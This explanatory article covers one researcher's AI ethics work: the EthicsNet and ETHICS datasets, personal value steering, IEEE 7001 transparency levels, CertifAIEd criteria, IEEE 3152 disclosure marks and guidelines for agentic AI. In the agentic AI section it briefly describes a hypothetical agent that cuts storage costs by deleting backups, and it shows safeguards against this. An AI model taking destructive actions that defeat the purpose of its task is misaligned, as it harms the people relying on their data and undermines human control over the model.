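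The main point still holds up fairly well. Developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which is closer to Worley's idea than to a collection of examples of good behaviour. But much of this feedback comes from paid raters and goes into fixed datasets, so the two approaches were easier to combine than Worley expected.

Lim's entry, EmpathyNet, also proposed a dataset, but one of facial expressions, gestures, tones of voice and words from films, because Lim thought people would disagree too much about whether an action was ethical. People agree much more readily that someone looks angry than that the anger is justified. In one task, the system would see a face and choose the matching tone of voice from four recordings, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reading emotions is only part of behaving well, though, since a skilled fraudster can do it too. Lim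 presented EmpathyNet as a small step towards EthicsNet's goal.

### What EthicsNet produced

EthicsNet probably never released the dataset. In August 2018 Watson told Irish Tech News that she was still trying to get the project "off the ground" and planning its development into 2019. In the later interview with GOTO, she was still working with EthicsNet "to try to create a data set". The Atlantic Council and the Lifeboat Foundation call EthicsNet a community that teaches prosocial behaviour to machines, and neither mentions a finished dataset.

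EthicsNet released a browser extension, which was last updated on 27 April 2022, according to its listing in Google's Chrome Web Store. In the description, EthicsNet still cites ImageNet as its inspiration, but now plans "a range of experiments" with several datasets and wants people to teach machines their own individual and cultural preferences. The listing shows version 0.1.22, one rating and four users, too few to have supplied examples on anything like the scale of ImageNet.

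### A dataset from elsewhere

Meanwhile, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced ETHICS in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. This public dataset has more than 130,000 English examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement. In one example, which begins with a request to walk the dog, the model has to label "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" as a reasonable excuse and "the neighbors don't walk their dog" as an unreasonable one.

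For well-being, people compared pairs of scenarios and said which was more pleasant. The model gives every scenario a score $U$. If people preferred scenario $s_1$ to scenario $s_2$, the model gets the pair right when

$$U(s_1) > U(s_2)$$

Eating an apple that turns out to be sour should therefore score higher than eating a sour laundry capsule. The size of the gap doesn't matter. Random guessing gets about half the pairs right.

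Lim had considered a text dataset like this and rejected it, because a model might learn which words tend to go with which labels, much as a spam filter does. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this by including examples with nearly the same wording but different labels. They also had several people label each example and discarded examples with low agreement. Suppose five people label each example independently, and it is kept only if all five agree. If each person has a 95% chance of choosing the usual label, about 77% of examples survive. If the chance is 70%, as it might be for a contested question, only about 17% do. The filter leaves clear-cut cases, on which the language models of 2020 did moderately well.

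ETHICS did part of what EthicsNet was meant to do by giving researchers a common test, but Hendrycks and colleagues said it was too small to teach a model ethics from scratch. It was also narrower than the worldwide collection Watson wanted, because its annotators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

Machine ethics still has no agreed standard for evaluating systems. Dennis and colleagues found that existing tests often don't specify whether they measure a system's ability to judge an action, compare several options or choose what to do. A system may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a chatbot that condemns lying may still lie. The tests also reveal little about which considerations led to an answer, and developers update their models so often that earlier results are hard to reproduce. Dennis and colleagues want a shared set of tests like those that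 sped up progress in other areas of AI. EthicsNet proposed something similar in 2018.

LaCroix and Luccioni think it is impossible to test whether a system is ethical. Such a test needs correct answers, and in their view researchers who supply them assume, without showing it, that there are objective moral facts. They prefer to talk about values, because people then have to say whose values they mean. A high score on ETHICS shows that a model can predict the judgements of a particular group of English speakers. A defender could reply that ETHICS avoids hard dilemmas and includes only cases on which nearly everyone agrees, but the agreement is among that same group. Knowing how well a model predicts their judgements is still useful, and it is consistent with what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend, as long as nobody calls the result a measure of ethics in general.

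### From shared ethics to personal values

Watson's doctoral work avoids much of this disagreement by fitting AI to one person at a time. The Lifeboat Foundation gives the title of her 2025 thesis as *An End-to-End Personal Fine-Tuning Framework for AI Value Alignment*. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. *Towards an End-to-End Personal Fine-Tuning Framework for AI Value Alignment* (Watson, Viana and colleagues, 2024), a journal article in the University of Gloucestershire's repository, proposes a way to adapt language models to a user's values, preferences and boundaries, and includes an experimental version.

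In a later form of the approach, the software learns what a user values by asking them to choose between two options at a time. It stores the results as numbers and as a network of linked facts that people can inspect. It then steers the model while the model is writing. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The software records the activations for a kind of answer the user likes, $a_+$, and for its opposite, $a_-$, and adds the difference to the model's current activations, $h$:

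$$h' = h + \alpha(a_+ - a_-)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strong the push is. Suppose that gentle answers have the activations (0.3, 0.6) and blunt ones have (0.9, 0.2). A real model has thousands of activations, but two are enough for this example. Subtracting blunt from gentle gives (−0.6, 0.4). With $\alpha = 0.5$, we add half of this difference to a current state of (0.8, 0.3) and get (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to gentle.

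This method suits matters of taste, such as tone or diet, where users can differ without harming anyone. It works less well when an AI's actions affect other people, because a user may want something unkind. The system then needs a minimum standard for everyone, and choosing that standard brings back the disagreements a personal approach was supposed to avoid.

*Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users choose sets of rules, such as a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and how strictly an AI agent must follow each set, from 1 to 5. Watson led the team, according to Singularity University's *A New Moral Compass for AI*. The system reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% in benchmark tests, but these tests measure how well a system avoids harmful behaviour and provide little evidence of how well it fits a particular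 person's values.

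## IEEE standards and certification: making AI systems open to inspection

At the IEEE, Watson joined groups that decided what people should be able to find out about an AI system and how an outsider could check that the information was there. This was a narrower problem than teaching machines to behave well.

The IEEE launched its initiative on ethics in AI in 2016, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Watson joined in the initiative's first year, going by the Lifeboat Foundation's date. More than 700 experts worked on its main reports, *Ethically Aligned Design*. One of the reports' principles is that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable". On their recommendation, the IEEE set up a working group to write a standard on transparency, and Watson became its vice-chair.

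### How the IEEE makes a standard

The IEEE's standards board must first authorise a project to develop a standard. A working group of volunteers then writes a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *IEEE*, a page from a European project that tracks technical standards, any expert can contribute, but only those who pay for membership of the IEEE's standards association, or a fee for the particular ballot, can vote on the draft. If the ballot succeeds and the board approves the standard, the IEEE publishes it.

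Developing an IEEE standard usually takes two to three years from authorisation, according to *Agentic AI systems in electrical power systems engineering*. The transparency standard, IEEE 7001, took five. It was authorised on 7 December 2016, approved on 8 December 2021 and published on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The draft was numbered P7001, in which the P stands for project.

A working group's chair runs the meetings and tries to get members to agree on a text. The vice-chair shares that work and stands in when needed. Neither can impose wording, because the draft has to pass a ballot. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, chaired the transparency group. The IEEE's record doesn't list a vice-chair, so Watson's title of vice-chair comes from her biographies. The published standard supports it, since the catalogue entry for Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022), *IEEE Standard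 for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, lists 21 contributors, with Winfield first, Watson second and most of the others in roughly alphabetical order. The entry doesn't show who wrote which part.

A standard sets out requirements, while certification is an assessor's formal finding that a particular product, organisation or person meets a set of them. A company can follow a standard without seeking certification. Watson worked on both standards and certification, in separate groups.

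### What IEEE 7001 asks for

Watson co-wrote *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) with 12 others. The paper explains the draft standard in detail and cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI called for transparency. The guidelines define transparency differently and often vaguely, which makes it hard to check whether anyone has followed them.

The working group defined transparency as passing information from a system or its designers to a person. The information has to be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the person can understand. That form depends on the person. Someone who lives with a care robot may want to know what it would do if she fell, while an accident investigator needs a record of what it did at each moment. The standard therefore treats five groups separately: users, the general public, safety certifiers,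 accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

Each group has a scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed product already had or could easily add, and made the higher levels hard enough to push designers beyond normal practice. At each level, the assessor checks only whether the required feature is present. For robots, the levels for two of the groups are roughly as follows.

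| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different situations | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes the main decisions |
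| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

Level 4 for investigators includes everything in the levels below it. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can offer the simulation instead of the manual.

For the public, the scale starts with a machine identifying itself as a machine, then adds information about the data the machine collects on bystanders. Certifiers first get documents on how the maker tested the system and, at higher levels, may get the source code and details of the training data. Lawyers can ask for evidence about the company, such as certified quality management at level 1, an ethical risk assessment at level 2 and complete audit trails at level 4.

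A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot that comes with a good manual and nothing else would comply. Winfield and colleagues know how low this bar is, and they say it is misleading to state only that a system complies. They want companies to report the result for every group.

### A toy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner

The standard can be used for a system transparency assessment, which examines an existing system, or a system transparency specification, which sets the levels a new product must reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each use with a fictional robot.

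The first is RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot, an internet connection and motors that let it crawl. An earlier risk assessment found, among other dangers, that a child might come to believe the bear cared about them, and that people might trip over it. It also found that the bear kept no log, so nobody could properly investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes the designers have since added one.

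| Group | RoboTED has | The vacuum cleaner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| General public | Level 1 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Accident investigators | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 2 | Level 4 |

RoboTED gets levels 1 and 2 for users because it has a manual for parents, with warnings about the risks, and an interactive online guide. It gets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It gets level 2 for certifiers because it has a safety certificate and an account of how the maker tested the bear, and level 2 for lawyers because it has an ethical risk assessment.

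Suppose a grandfather trips over the bear in a dark hallway. At level 2, the log shows an investigator that the child called the bear at 19:42, that its motors started two seconds later, and that it stopped at the door. At level 3, the log would also show the bear's decision to go to the child. Only at level 4 would it include the reason for stopping, perhaps that the camera could no longer detect a face. Without that reason, the investigator may have to guess what caused the accident.

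The second robot is a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, from a fictional company called nextVac. Here the company chooses the levels before it designs the product. It wants level 3 for investigators, so its engineers know from the start that they need a log of the main decisions. It also has to justify what it leaves out, and it decides against level 4 because the cleaner has only a few behaviours and doesn't learn, so the reasons for its decisions should be fairly obvious.

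Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the standard has limits. It doesn't tell engineers how to build any of these features, and in 2021 some of the higher levels depended on unfinished research, including work on robots that answer "why" questions. A language model can now easily produce a fluent answer, but the standard requires an honest one that reflects the real cause, which is much harder to test. Explanations can also make people trust a system too much, and a truthful answer from RoboTED might reveal private information about the child. The published standard also doesn't cover what one system discloses to another, which matters more now that AI agents deal with each other.

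### ECPAIS and its transparency criteria

The IEEE launched the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS) in October 2018. Its founding members included the consultancy Accenture, the City of Vienna and Finland's Ministry of Finance. By February 2020 the IEEE had criteria for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and later added privacy. The programme then became IEEE CertifAIEd, which offers certification under these criteria.

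Watson chaired the 17-person expert group on transparency and is listed as its chair in the specification that the IEEE (2022) published. Jonathan Barr was vice-chair, and Ali Hessami, a safety engineer, was technical editor. The document carries a prominent notice that it is not an IEEE standard, since it hasn't gone through the same consensus process.

The group identified six factors that help transparency, which it called drivers, and three that hinder it, which it called inhibitors. The drivers include good management, predictable behaviour and users' control over their data. The inhibitors are hiding a system's effects, fear of legal liability and the protection of trade secrets. Listing the inhibitors is useful because a company may have good policies on paper and still withhold information that could help someone sue it.

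Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to decide on small loans. Under the driver on awareness, the bank has to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, can opt out, and can challenge a decision effectively. An assessor would ask for evidence, such as the notice customers see first, a way to reach a human, and a procedure for complaints, and would score it from 1 to 5. A score of 3 is normally a pass, though a particularly risky part of a system may need a higher score.

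The assessor first works out how much harm the system could do. A low-impact system has to meet only the smallest set of requirements, while one that could injure people or damage their welfare has to meet them all. The public specification covers only the first of three tiers of detail, so an outsider couldn't use it to repeat a full assessment. Most of the evidence it lists is documents and procedures. In the bank's case, an assessor would need to check the outcomes of past complaints to learn whether challenging a decision ever works.

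### "Credit score-like mechanisms"

Watson's biographies on Coursera and elsewhere describe the two transparency groups as engineering "credit score-like mechanisms to safeguard algorithmic trust". Both schemes rate systems and the organisations behind them, not people. The comparison presumably means that a buyer could use a rating to decide whether to trust a system without investigating it fully, much as a lender uses a credit score.

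The comparison to a credit score fits CertifAIEd better than IEEE 7001. CertifAIEd combines evidence into an overall score, while IEEE 7001 keeps the five groups separate. A total would hide differences between the groups. RoboTED's highest levels add up to 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, but a robot with level 5 for investigators, level 4 for lawyers and nothing for anyone else would also total 9, and its owner wouldn't even have a manual. Unlike a credit score, which predicts whether someone will repay a debt, neither scheme predicts whether a system will cause harm.

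### Telling people what they are dealing with

Watson's clearest leadership role in a published standard is in IEEE 3152. The official record, IEEE (2024), lists her as chair of the working group and 11 December 2024 as the approval date. The 42-page standard was published on 9 May 2025, according to the sales listing for IEEE (2025).

IEEE 7001 already calls for a machine to identify itself at level 1 for the public, and IEEE 3152 provides a common way to do this. *IEEE 3152* (Watson, 2025) distinguishes five cases: a real person, an autonomous AI, a mixed system under human oversight, a person whose actions an AI is steering, and media that AI has substantially altered. Each can be marked with an icon, a sound, or a file metadata tag that other software can read.

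In the fourth case, a helpline caller hears a human employee who is reading out whatever an AI puts on the screen. Saying that the caller is talking to a human would be true but misleading about who is making the decisions.

The standard covers only what a communicator declares. An earlier project description, IEEE's *Standard for the Description of the Natural or Artificial Character*, excludes tests for whether something is a machine. A fraudster with a cloned voice can leave out the mark or use the one for humans. Watson argues that the marks help to prevent impersonation, but they can do this only if people or platforms can check them some other way. They are more useful with honest companies that would otherwise each invent a different notice. Watson also reports that a growing number of organisations are trying the marks, but she names none.

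### Credentials and the European code

According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Watson has worked since 2020 with CertNexus, a company that certifies technology workers, on an ethics certification for people who build or use emerging technologies. This is probably CertNexus's Certified Ethical Emerging Technologist credential. It certifies a person's knowledge, so it doesn't show that the products they work on are safe. Watson says on her website that her work on standards and credentials is generally unpaid.

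The Lifeboat Foundation also lists her as an expert on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI from 2024. The code helps companies that make large AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed. Watson wasn't one of the thirteen, so "expert" most likely means she was one of the participants who could comment on drafts. No public record links her to a particular passage.

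### Guidelines for AI agents

Watson's most recent standards work concerns agentic AI, whose mistakes may spread further than a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone notices them. Watson chairs a volunteer group on the subject and signed an early draft of its guidelines with Hessami in May 2024. The group's website (Watson and Hessami, *Safer Agentic AI*) lists 34 contributors, half of them regular.

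The group uses the same method as the CertifAIEd criteria, this time with nine drivers and seven inhibitors. The drivers include matching an agent's goals to human values, security, and a proper way to end a task. Watson's biography on the website calls the group an IEEE focus group, while the group calls itself a "community of practice". Its guidelines are advice and not an IEEE standard.

Kogan Page's *A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, an article promoting the related book, turns some of this into practical steps. For example, a company might tell an agent to reduce its data storage costs, and the agent could do so by deleting the backups. Under the guidelines, the company would first write down what the agent must never do, and test whether it could follow the instruction while defeating its purpose. The company would also let the agent read the storage records but not delete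 files, require human approval for deletions, and keep a way to undo them. Security engineers have long limited permissions in this way, so the guidelines are useful mainly for bringing such measures together.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, thanks Watson and Hessami by name in *Annex V* for contributing to its research on agentic AI. Its acknowledgements also list Google, Meta and several academics, so the regulator consulted the group but didn't necessarily adopt its advice.

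### Do voluntary standards change anything?

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, and a company that adopts it can choose which levels to aim for. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes the standard as requiring systems to disclose how they work and what their limits are, so that users can contest decisions. This overstates the standard's strength, since a manual can be enough to comply.

A voluntary standard can become binding when someone else adopts it. If a hospital writes nextVac's specification into a purchase contract, the company is obliged to deliver a level 3 log. A court might also consider a published standard when deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care. *IEEE 7010* (2020), on a related standard for well-being, accepts that such standards are a form of industry self-governance but also discusses their relevance to law. The IEEE is at a disadvantage in the EU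 because it is not one of the European bodies that produce the officially recognised standards used under the AI Act. Companies that follow certain of those standards can presume that they meet the matching legal requirements.

A transparent system can still do harm. RoboTED's manual warns parents that a child may become addicted to the bear, but the warning may not prevent it. Flight recorders make flying safer because investigators study the recordings and the industry has to act on what they find. IEEE 7001 can supply similar recordings for AI, but it can't create the investigators or give them authority.

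The evidence of uptake is modest so far. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats IEEE 7001 as a way to measure transparency, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes ECPAIS in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Winfield and colleagues suggested a harder test, whether others would develop versions of the standard for particular fields, such as healthcare or driverless cars. The IEEE lists no active projects for their working group, though another group could develop them.

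The IEEE's CertifAIEd programme now certifies both products and individuals, according to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*, and training for individuals typically costs €1,083. AI CERTs, a company that sells its own AI certifications, says the IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries in late 2024, and mentions a pilot in Vienna. The figure does not show how many products the assessors have examined or failed. The Vienna pilot is more telling, because a city can require certification for the AI systems it buys.
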